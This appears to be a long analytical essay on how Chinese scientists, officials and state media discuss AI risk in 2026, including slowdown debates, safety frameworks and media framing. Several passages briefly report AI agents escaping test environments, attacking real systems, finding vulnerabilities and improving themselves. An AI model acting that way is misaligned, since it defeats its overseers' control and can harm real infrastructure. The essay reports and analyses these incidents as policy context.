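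Zhang Bo, by contrast, has a commercial interest in what he recommends. He calls for rigorous evaluation and supervision throughout development, a kind of service that RealAI, where he is chief scientist, could sell. But his criticism of neural networks also follows from his long-held view of AI's three generations, and other researchers can check it without trusting him. The commercial link is a better reason to question how much testing he thinks society should buy than to doubt that the weaknesses exist.

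Zhang Hongjiang's financial interest is less clear. An investor in AI companies would normally lose money if developers spent less on new capabilities, so his advice seems to go against his interest. But it might serve his interest if his firm held large stakes in companies that test or protect AI, and Yicai's article doesn't discuss the firm's investments.

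## Scientists, executives and writers who reassure

Zhang Hongjiang said in September 2026 that national interests must give way when humanity's survival is at risk. Other prominent Chinese figures think that it is far too early for such sacrifices, or that the danger is of a different kind. They offer four main reassurances:

- Development comes first, and worries about AI don't justify holding it back.
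- AI is an engineered system, so rules can manage it.
- Chinese models aren't yet strong enough to show the dangers that American laboratories report.
- AI continues human civilisation, so people need not fear it.

### The Hong Kong forum of 2 December 2026

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the 2026 International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore on 2 December. The official theme was a trustworthy, safe and inclusive future for AI in an age of human-machine coexistence. The forum had two high-level dialogues and four thematic sessions, and its subjects ranged from law to children's welfare, according to the overseas edition of *People's Daily*.

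The opening speeches were uncontroversial. Harry Shum (沈向洋), who chairs the university's council, said that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do, according to Xinhua. Hong Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, wanted rules that serve both innovation and the public interest. Neither report of these speeches mentions the forum's argument over whether to slow AI down. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describe that argument in English, but both rely on the South China Morning Post, so the quotations may be translations. The speakers were also addressing an international audience outside the mainland.

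On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), followed up his September call for a slowdown with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for American law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He also disclosed in it that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had also slowed its internal work, "at a real competitive cost", and he and OpenAI's president proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

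Gao Wen, the head of the Peng Cheng Laboratory, rejected such calls. "Development is paramount," he said, and he opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". He thought regulators should concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy, but should restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke (龚克), who runs the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace and objected to powerful people with vested interests setting it. He described AI as a system that people engineer, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. He also asked for mandatory incident reports.

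Xue Lan, who has long argued that governance lags behind the technology, moderated the panel and sounded more worried, warning that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Much of the discussion concerned recursive self-improvement, and the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Xue said that the process has begun. In July he had told *People's Daily* that people must avoid reaching the stage where no engineers are involved. The two statements are compatible, since AI can help to build its successors long before engineers are no longer involved.

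The Turkish site also suggests that Xue preferred stronger monitoring to a slowdown. Kanchwala and Faisal don't attribute this view to him, so it is unclear where he stood on the forum's main dispute.

The panellists were more positive about working with Washington on safety. After the September summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. Gong wanted them to put the mechanism into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. Little seems to have happened since the September summit. According to Kanchwala, the officials responsible did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting at November's APEC summit in Shenzhen. Gao also argued for cooperation, saying it would speed up AI progress.

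### Development comes first

Delay also does harm, which is the best argument for Gao's position. If AI can help find drugs or improve hospitals in a poor province, people go without those benefits every month that regulators hold it back, whereas the catastrophe may never come. A country that falls behind also has to buy the technology from others and has fewer engineers who understand how it fails.

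Gong had made a similar case to a domestic audience on 28 October in *对话龚克* (2026), an interview for the Chinese business news site Caixin. Its headline, which adapts the old Party saying about development and security, said that AI development and *anquan* had to go together and that "not developing is the greatest danger" (不发展才是最大的不安全). The word translated here as "danger" is literally "non-*anquan*", so a reader might think of American chip controls as readily as of faulty software.

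The strength of Gong and Gao's case depends on what kind of development they want to protect. At Davos in January 2026, Gong explained that China's "AI Plus" plan emphasised spreading and using AI over building AGI, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). The plan aims for 70 per cent penetration of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A hospital or factory can adopt existing models while laboratories wait before training stronger ones. Gao's argument is therefore strong against broad restrictions on AI products, but weaker against the American proposals, which mainly concern the most capable new models. It would be somewhat stronger against those proposals if companies needed much better models before they could rely on agents.

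Zhang Yaqin has rejected the idea of finishing the models first and regulating them afterwards. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, gives a more technical reason in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026). Safety researchers usually find and fix flaws in a finished system, but he said this was becoming "increasingly inadequate" because new risks may emerge as models become more capable. Some models can already carry out attacks autonomously, and he warned that their successors could threaten critical infrastructure. Dong's company sells AI safety services, so he has a commercial interest in earlier and more frequent checks, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

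Gao acknowledges more of the danger than "development is paramount" suggests. He makes an exception for systems that exceed their design or rewrite their goals, which are close to what Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi fear. He also co-authored the 2021 paper on the possible catastrophe from AGI. His exception resembles the position of Amodei, who also wants special limits on AI that improves itself.

Gao's exception is hard to apply, however, because engineers find out what a large model can do only after training it. The exception could be read to cover almost every frontier model, or only systems already caught changing their goals. Xue's warning shows why the narrower reading would be risky. If developers can't tell in advance when a model will cross a limit, a regulator who waits for proof will probably act too late.

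### Doubts about American motives

Many Chinese commentators add that a slowdown would mainly help the Americans who propose it. HK01's *AI科企巨頭齊呼籲發展減速* reports that after Amodei's first essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition, saying these would only disrupt global governance. Faisal writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering to preserve American supremacy. That goes further than HK01's account of Guo's remarks, though Chinese newspapers did make the accusation.

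In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a *Global Times* article for foreign readers, Qi (2026) cites Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. For mainland readers, *三大CEO呼吁AI"降速" 安全与发展的平衡之道* (2026), a report from the news site Guancha, relays the criticism that slowing down benefits the leaders and holds back those trying to catch up. The report also questions Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. It points out that xAI's Grok 4.7 gave up on tasks too early, but this is weak evidence about what another company's best model can do.

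The suspicion has some basis in what Amodei wrote. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his September essay on the need "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. A Chinese developer could reasonably read this as a request to slow down while the other side secured its lead. Some Americans were suspicious for other reasons. According to HK01, Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse, and the Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht warned that compulsory audits would probably let the leading companies capture their regulators.

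HK01's *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展* carried a more balanced assessment from Zhu Youping (朱幼平) of the State Information Center, a government research body. He saw both real anxiety about safety and obvious commercial calculation in the American calls to slow AI development. Small companies may be unable to afford audits, outside evaluation and constant monitoring. But he also said that as agents spread, occasional accidents might become frequent, systemic risks. He proposed small, quick rules and open models that outsiders can test.

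A warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be true. Anthropic's training delay is modest evidence that its concern is more than talk. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay less than two weeks after the company went public, when investors would normally want to hear about growth. But according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accuses the executives of protecting their market dominance but concedes that "legitimate safety concerns around AI require global discussion".

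Dong Ting (董汀) of Tsinghua University approaches the question of motives differently. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published in the English-language *China Daily*, Dong (2025) asks, "if the threat is truly existential, why can't even survival unite humanity?" She describes experts who repeatedly agree on the risks at conferences and sign declarations, then watch their countries go back to competing.

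Dong argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition. American talk of existential risk from frontier models draws attention to Silicon Valley's products and presents its companies as both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics, where it can extend its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, a phrase that challenges Western dominance. Companies and professions likewise emphasise the risks they are best placed to address. Dong wants the public to develop "risk immunity", which means asking who benefits from a warning and believing neither doomsday prophecies nor utopian promises.

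She is fairer than most of the commentators on motives, because she applies the argument to China as well. But countries can fail to cooperate against a danger they all believe in. HK01 cites a report by the American research institute RAND that treats the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. As long as both governments expect the gains from getting there first to exceed the risks, each speeds up for fear that the other will, and both put speed ahead of safety. This explains Dong's paradox without assuming that anyone invented the risk.

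Interests can influence which dangers people talk about, but not whether an agent gets out of its test environment. Dong partly accepts this, writing that acknowledging construction "doesn't mean denying reality" and that technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential. She wants different systems of governance to compete and learn from each other, rather than one global agreement. That could work well for labelling or liability, where a country can copy a neighbour's better rule. It is less convincing for loss of control, since one country's failed experiment could harm the rest.

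### AI as an engineered system

Gong compares AI with aviation, an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Early flying was extremely dangerous. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators made it safe while the number of flights grew enormously, partly by investigating crashes and near misses and sharing what they learned. Nobody had to halt aviation until engineers understood everything that could go wrong. On this argument, because people build AI too, they can find and correct its faults, and governments can require them to. Gong told Caixin that people shouldn't demand absolute safety and stand still, and that engineers should build ethical standards into their designs.

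Yao's point about missing guarantees is the obvious reply, since engineers can calculate how a wing will bear a load it has never carried. He Jifeng, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a forum in Shanghai in November that AI should never become a "black box". He asked for systems whose behaviour people can explain, verify and trace, and for formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets a specification. He seems to share Gong's confidence in engineering, but today's large models mostly lack the qualities he asked for.

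Aircraft and AI also fail differently. After a plane crash, the industry can ground similar aircraft while investigators work, and learn from what went wrong. People might not get that chance after losing control of AI.

The aviation comparison implies stricter rules than Gong's remark about market forces does. An airline can't sell seats on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, regardless of demand. A similar rule for AI would resemble one of Amodei's principles, under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would examine models and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one, according to UA.News. Gong rejected a slowdown chosen by company executives, but certification would probably slow some releases too.

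By asking for mandatory incident reports, Gong also accepts that serious accidents will happen and that companies may not volunteer the details. Amodei's principles require public reports of serious incidents too, so the two men agree on this measure even though Gong opposes the slowdown.

Such reports would be useful even to people who fear extinction, because a loss of control can have near misses, such as July's break-in at Hugging Face. They would help less if developers failed to notice the warning signs, a possibility Xue raised in Hong Kong. China and the United States would also have to decide whether it counts as an "accident" when an agent gets out of a test environment but damages nothing. A definition based only on damage would leave out many of the most informative cases.

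### Too weak to show the danger

Eric Xu (徐直军), the rotating chairman of Huawei, told reporters in Shanghai in September 2026 that American developers may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot, because the Americans have much more computing power. He concluded that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks as well. He doesn't claim that rules can already manage frontier AI. Stan (2026) notes in *'Speed up their pace'* that the New York Post reported Xu as saying that Chinese companies *must* speed up, which loses the hesitation in the Reuters version.

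The argument has some merit. Researchers can't study a behaviour that their models don't yet show, and rules written for imagined failures may miss the real ones. It also makes little sense to ask a trailing laboratory to slow down because a leading one has seen danger, at least until the trailing one gets closer. Zilan Qian, a researcher who studies Chinese AI, accepted the premise, saying that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because their work is closer to the frontier.

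How reassuring this is depends on the size of the gap. Executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said in January 2026 that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the US, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing for permission to buy American chips. A few months later, an Alibaba Cloud manager told an audience in Shenzhen that China was only "100 days behind" in frontier model abilities, according to Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (2026). Qian wrote in December that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models months behind.

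Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, in March 2026. If these are ratings from head-to-head comparisons, as the scale suggests, the percentage means little, because such ratings have no natural zero. Most of this evidence fits a lag of several months better than a widening gap or near equality.

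A lag of several months doesn't justify much delay in preparing. If Chinese developers were 100 days behind in hacking as well as in general ability, they would have matched the hacking ability shown in the mid-July break-in by late October, about five weeks after Xu spoke. The 100-day figure is one manager's estimate and may not apply to hacking, but even a lag of a year would leave little time to build and test safeguards. Some dangers don't require the strongest models, as the attacks with DeepSeek's model showed.

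Chinese laboratories can also prepare for a dangerous system before building one, by studying published investigations and reproducing some of the tests on their own models. Incident reports of the kind Gong wants would give them more to study. They would still learn more from a frontier model of their own, so Xu is right that experience matters, but building one to gain that experience, as he recommends, is itself hazardous.

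Huawei makes AI chips and would profit if Chinese developers bought more computing power, so Xu has a commercial reason to recommend speed. He still acknowledges much of the danger. He allows that the Americans may be seeing something real, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they invented the danger to hold China back. He also said that developers had to "strike a balance between driving AI development and managing AI risk".

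### AI as a continuation of human civilisation

Zhang Xiaoyu (张笑宇), who writes popular books about technology and civilisation, reassures in a less practical way, by presenting AI as a continuation of human civilisation that people need not fear.

There is still a case for this view even if AI becomes far more capable than people, as parents don't usually think it a disaster when their children surpass them. Civilisations last because each generation passes on its languages, techniques and institutions, and people have always taught these to strangers as well as to their own children. Large language models learn from what people have written. If later systems develop that inheritance further than people could, much of what humanity values might outlast it.

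People who make this argument accept much of what the warners predict. Dong Ting mentions Geoffrey Hinton's usual lecture title, which is the question of whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence. Someone who thinks AI will continue civilisation can answer yes and remain calm, because the disagreement is about whether replacement would be a loss.

Zeng Yi's warning about bad human behaviour in the training data applies here, since AI would inherit that too. The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks, because children share most of their parents' needs and emotions and grow up among people who can correct them for years, while an AI system might share none of those needs.

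The people alive when such a system arrived would have more at stake than their culture. A machine civilisation could preserve every Tang poem and still leave no room for human beings, which few readers would find comforting. Huang Tiejun's hope that AGI will carry civilisation into space while humans look after the Earth is more attractive because it leaves humans a place. But explaining why the machines would leave the Earth to humans raises the same problems of control and values that worry Yao and Zeng.

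## How much room Chinese media and officials give to warnings

Warnings and reassurances about AI reach the Chinese public through largely the same editors, most of whom work for the Party or the state. These editors let many warnings through. In July 2026 a Party newspaper printed experts' statements that people might lose control of AI and that nobody yet had an effective answer. But the statements appeared within a full page about ethics, with no headline drawing attention to them.

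Before a warning appears, someone has to choose the occasion and the expert, write the questions, cut the answers, write a headline, and decide where to run the piece. Other outlets then decide whether to republish it. Outsiders usually see only the published piece, so they can seldom tell whether an editor cut a warning or the expert never gave one.

### A television programme

On 18 July 2026, the day after Xi Jinping opened WAIC, CCTV's current affairs programme *Topics in Focus* devoted an episode to his speech. The guests were there to explain what the president had said, and this limited them from the start. Two days later, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published an English transcript, *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), probably because the centre's secretary-general, Yao Xu, was one of the guests.

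CCTV used nine quotations from four people. Five were from Xue Lan and two were from Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The other two were from Yao and from Wei Kai, who runs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. None of the nine mentions loss of control, misuse or an accident. Xue raised the only specific worry, that many developing countries' languages and cultures might be poorly represented.

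The narrator did mention loss of control once, near the end, in words that closely follow Xi's speech as MIRI quotes it. So viewers heard the warning as coming from Xi, and heard the experts approve of his speech as a whole.

Xue gave a stronger warning at the end of the month, when he told *People's Daily* that loss of control was AI's most concerning risk. The CCTV producers may not have asked him about it or may have cut his answer, or he may have thought a programme about the president's speech was the wrong place for it.

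### A newspaper page

On 24 July the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, which is mainly for Chinese readers abroad, ran a full page of questions and answers with three experts. One journalist, Wang Meihua, asked the questions, edited the page and wrote the column beside it. The page was the third in a series on the "questions of the times", a phrase from Xi's WAIC speech. Its headline, "When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?", is close to the third of the four questions Xi posed in that speech. Xi had again supplied the subject, but this time the experts had more room.

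Wang opened by asking about AI's most prominent ethical challenges. Zhang Weiwei (张薇薇), a security scholar at the China Institute of International Studies, listed privacy, bias and deepfakes, then said that the risk most worth guarding against was that AI might go out of control (最值得警惕的，还是人工智能可能失控的风险). She said governments agree that people must be in charge, but not on where, to what extent or by what means.

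Asked the same question, Wei Kai named fake content, people's growing reliance on machines to make their decisions, and emotional attachment to chatbots. He didn't mention loss of control, so if Wang had invited only Wei, readers would have come away with a quite different idea of the worst danger.

Liang Zheng of Tsinghua gave the strongest warning about halfway through. He said that nobody can guarantee that AI will act as people intend, and that some models had this year shown signs of finding vulnerabilities, launching attacks and even improving themselves. He added that "we still lack effective means of response" (我们目前尚缺乏有效应对手段). He wanted research into how models work, and red lines like those for gene editing, where people forbid certain work until they understand the consequences. That comes close to a pause on the most dangerous research. Wang then asked whether research into how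 models work meant using technology to solve technology's own problems, but didn't ask what the red lines would forbid.

None of the page's four subheadings mentions loss of control. Wang's column is about students who let AI think for them. Liang answered the last question, about how ordinary people should treat AI, by first advising them to embrace it and start early.

| Main subject of the experts' statements | *Topics in Focus*, 9 quotations | *People's Daily* overseas edition, 15 answers |
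|---|---|---|
| Risks and how to govern them | 3 | 9 |
| Benefits and everyday use | 1 | 4 |
| China's diplomacy, or praise for Xi's speech | 5 | 2 |
| *Statements that mention loss of control* | *0* | *3* |

Sorting the statements takes some judgement, such as counting Xue's remark about languages as a risk. But praise for the speech and for China's diplomacy crowded out the risks on television, while optimism about AI didn't do so in either piece. Nobody seems to have counted systematically how often Chinese media cover the dangers of AI, or what share of that coverage concerns loss of control. Two pieces from one week in July, both prompted by the same speech, are weak evidence of either.

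### How much leeway experts have

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that experts have "considerable leeway", but this applies only within the fuzzy limits of acceptable debate and only while the leadership has no clear opinion.

If that is right, experts should disagree most where policy is open and sound most alike where it is settled. The proposed AI law is one open question. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared when The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* described the plans. Scholars have been free to write their own drafts.

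Zhou Hui (周辉) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has gone further than most. According to issue 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, he argued in an academic journal in 2025 that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wants the State Council to have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. He also called China's existing rules fragmented, weakly enforced and unclear about who is in charge. His article is much blunter than the two July pieces, but law journals have far fewer readers.

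The quotations on *Topics in Focus* fit the other half of the claim, since a guest can hardly dispute the president's speech on state television. But the claim is hard to disprove, because whenever experts disagree, someone can say that policy must still have been undecided. A fairer test needs a subject where outsiders can tell when official language changed, such as loss of control.

### Loss of control in official texts

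| Date | Text | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | A future scenario that drafters "could not rule out" |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in machine intelligence, and a new principle of preventing loss of control |
| January 2026 | Xi's speech to the Politburo | "Technological loss of control" among the new risks of future industries |
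| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Signs that AI is already improving itself |

The standards committee TC260 issued the first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Concordia AI's newsletter called it China's first such framework with substantial treatment of frontier risks. The first edition included a scenario in which AI competes with people for control. The second edition made this scenario more abrupt by having AI make an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it seeks power, according to a Reuters report on NDTV.

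The second edition is better at identifying risks than at proposing remedies. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), welcomed its warning that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. They found its proposed remedy unsatisfying, as it was only to assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from open models.

Official procedures changed more slowly than official language. In the same month as the second edition, TC260 published guidelines for AI emergencies. They covered harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and their example for the most severe of four levels was large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. According to issue 23 of AI Safety in China, the guidelines did not mention loss of control.

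By 2026, officials were writing rules that could help manage the risks of AI agents. The May guidelines require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. The Standard reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The third edition of TC260's framework devotes nine of the 48 pages in its Chinese text to managing agents' risks, and lists preventing loss of control last among its five principles. China Daily also put agents in the headline of *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

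Xi's remarks on 30 January show how official editors treat even the leader's warnings. He was speaking at a Politburo study session, which ChinaTalk describes as a regular two-hour meeting on a subject the general secretary considers a priority. This session covered "future industries", including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and AI-driven robots. Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), CAICT's president, gave the lecture.

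Xinhua reported in its summary of the speech only that China should "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). When the Party journal *Qiushi* published the text about four months later, the same passage listed "technological loss of control, ethical misconduct and data abuse" (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用) and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Either Xinhua left the phrase out of its summary or someone added it before *Qiushi* published the text.

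The phrase is modest evidence of concern about AI. It takes up four characters in the last of five points, and it could apply to biomanufacturing as easily as to robots. The Politburo had dealt with AI more directly in 2025. In February, according to Concordia AI, it classed AI risks under public security, together with disaster prevention. In April it held a study session on AI. In the summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, Xi mainly wanted China to excel in AI, but he also asked for AI laws and risk monitoring.

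China's leaders became more explicit about AI risk in the summer of 2026. In June, Premier Li Qiang told an audience in Dalian that people could lose control of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Xi's WAIC speech followed in July.

Experts kept raising concerns after Xi's speech. Liang said a week later that China lacked effective means of response, and Xue brought up a pause soon afterwards. The leadership has decided that people must keep control of AI, and no expert in either July piece disputes this. How likely people are to lose control, and what China should give up to prevent that, are still open questions. These statements are consistent with the claim that experts have leeway, but both come from well-connected professors, and a junior researcher may have less freedom.

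### Who follows whom

Scientists raised the danger before officials did. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues wrote about an uncontrollable AGI in 2021. Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue warned in *Science* of an irreversible loss of control less than four months before TC260 published its first framework. This order doesn't prove that the framework's drafters were listening to the scientists, because both groups could read the same foreign research.

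Experts can directly influence the text of the frameworks. According to Xinhua's notice of the third edition, research institutes and companies helped write it under the internet regulator's guidance. But officials also risk little by accepting an idea there, since nobody has to obey the frameworks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that academics debate AI governance intensely but with limited effect on policy. It also argues that the regulator has become cautious about binding rules and uses the yearly updates to keep its influence.

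By September 2026, wording was also coming from China's top leadership. TC260 opens the preface to the third edition with phrases that CCTV's narrator had used in July to summarise Xi's speech, and presents the document as an attempt to answer his four questions.

Officials also give some experts a platform. After the second edition came out, Wang Yingchun (王迎春) of the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained the new principle in a commentary on the regulator's website. China Daily (2025) reported that he called it a "major leap" and linked the framework to humanity's long-term survival. Editors who want to publish something similar can now cite the regulator. That may be partly why Zeng Yi, who defended the pause letter in a Shanghai daily in 2023, was discussing superintelligence in *People's Daily* by January 2026, though his growing prominence could also explain it.

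Events have influenced officials too. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard. OpenAI's agents had done this in July. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

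Officials most likely took the idea partly from experts and then made it easier for experts to repeat. Yao, Zeng and Xue all discussed it before it appeared in official texts, so they evidently didn't need permission to start.

### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT, whose president lectured the Politburo in January, doesn't treat loss of control as urgent. In a report that it released on 24 November 2025, it ranked AI risks by three criteria: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. The Concordia AI newsletter gives these examples:

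- Leaks of data from chatbots in some industries are a medium priority. The harm is relatively small, but it is likely and the technology is mature.
- Loss of control of a self-aware AGI is a medium-to-low priority. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.

CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for the second kind. The ranking is a sensible guide to where inspectors should spend their time this year, but a less convincing guide to what matters most. If one danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as another but is only a hundredth as likely, its expected harm (severity multiplied by likelihood) is still ten times as great. CAICT also ranks loss of control lower because the technology is immature, but that immaturity is presumably much of the reason it considers the danger unlikely, so it may be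 counting the same fact twice.

The report reflects official thinking more closely than a professor's interview does. Its four authors come from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In the preface to the published text, dated January 2026, CAICT writes that industry can develop sustainably only if a "safety core" is built into the "flywheel" of development. Concordia AI reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made a similar argument at Davos in 2025, comparing safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Such warnings fit easily into official texts because they present safety as a way to further development.

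CAICT's tests have followed similar priorities. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. The May 2025 update reported only on hallucination (invented facts), and ChinAI sees a trend towards narrower testing. CAICT has put more work into testing for hacking risks. It tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.

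CAICT made the ranking before the Hugging Face break-in and Xi's WAIC speech, so it may rank loss of control higher now. But in July, Wei Kai's answer in *People's Daily* was still about fake content and dependence.

### Warnings that officials promote

In his September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, also warned about foreign models. NDTV reports that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, and called for AI security to be strengthened in all areas. The danger is real, since people could use such models to attack power grids or banks. But his essay is about *anquan* in the sense of security, and because the danger he describes comes from abroad, it gives Chinese readers no reason to ask a Chinese laboratory to slow down.

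Experts at security institutions often warn about the two kinds of danger together. Li Yan (李艳) of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a national security think tank, warned in a 2025 interview that people could lose control of self-learning AI and that great powers could misjudge each other. She also accused Washington of waging a "tech war". The summary in AI Safety in China suggests she was sincere about both dangers. Criticizing the United States probably also makes it easier to publish a warning about AI, though her interview alone isn't enough to prove this.

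Officials treat the same warning differently depending on who gives it. The Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September, after American executives had called for a slowdown. The next day he urged countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent [AI] from getting out of control", ETV Bharat reports. The two statements are compatible if Guo was objecting to the Americans' motives. A *China Daily* editorial that week called the executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to Channel NewsAsia. *Global Times* attacked them too, but added that excluding China would itself increase the risk of losing control.

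State bodies publish unflattering findings about Chinese AI, as CAICT did with its coding tests. State media, including *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper, also covered Concordia AI's platform for monitoring frontier risks. Official coverage therefore extends beyond foreign dangers, but a minister's article is likely to reach far more people than a table of test results.

Official summaries of meetings where experts warn about AI can also omit those warnings. In November 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises. About 40 experts contributed to the report, which warned of risks to "even human survival". AI Safety in China found that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

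### Subjects that seldom come up

The state's own use of AI is almost absent from both July pieces. Wang Meihua raised it once, asking who is responsible as AI takes part in driving, medical diagnosis and "even public decision-making" (甚至公共决策). Liang's answer covered office software, cars and surgical robots, but not public decisions. Zhang Weiwei did discuss autonomous weapons, without naming any country, and said that military secrecy makes it hard to verify whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. She also said that systemic discrimination was less prominent in Chinese society than in Europe and America.

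Criticism of particular Chinese policies is equally rare. Liang accused some unnamed carmakers of misleading drivers about what their cars can do, but praised the regulator for issuing dozens of rules quickly. Zhou Hui's attack on fragmented and poorly enforced rules shows that an established scholar can be much harsher in a specialist journal.

Few experts ask Chinese developers to slow down, and Zeng asked only for a slightly slower pace in *People's Daily*. Making such requests has probably become more awkward since state media called the American proposals a plot, because a Chinese scientist who asks for something similar can sound as if he is repeating those proposals.

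Censorship in China is well documented, but no case seems to have come to light in which censors deleted a scientist's warning about loss of control of AI. In November 2025 the Politburo held a session on controlling online debate, and CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* notes that Xi seemed to regard AI more as a help with this than as a threat. The news app Jinri Toutiao said that it blocked more than 930,000 items in 2024, but these were low-quality texts written by AI, not warnings about AI.

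The evidence for self-restraint is therefore mostly silence, which can have other explanations. Liang may have left out public decisions because he was being careful, because he knows more about cars, or because an editor shortened his answer. A deleted WeChat post or an unedited interview transcript would be much better evidence.

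## The World Artificial Intelligence Conference as a stage for warnings

Many of these scientists speak each year at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, in front of China's top officials, foreign delegations and a large public. At the July 2026 conference, Xi Jinping made his first known reference specifically to loss of control of AI. WAIC is also a trade fair, and many visitors come mainly for the robots.

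### How the conference works

WAIC is largely Shanghai's own event. In the Sinica podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech*, Kaiser Kuo and his guests describe it as "Shanghai's baby", unlike the Wuzhen internet conference, which the national internet regulator runs. The central government has backed WAIC from the start. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) reports that Shanghai officials introduced it in 2018 as an event that several government bodies, including the State Council and the industry ministry, had approved and would co-host. The city's AI plan for 2019 to 2021 called it a "hub-type innovation platform" that would attract resources from around the world.

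| Part of the conference | Who listens | Who speaks, and how freely |
|---|---|---|
| Opening ceremony | Foreign leaders and senior officials, then the country through state media | The president or premier and foreign leaders, from prepared texts |
| Main forum and plenary sessions | Invited guests and people who watch online | Officials and leading scientists, mostly in careful language |
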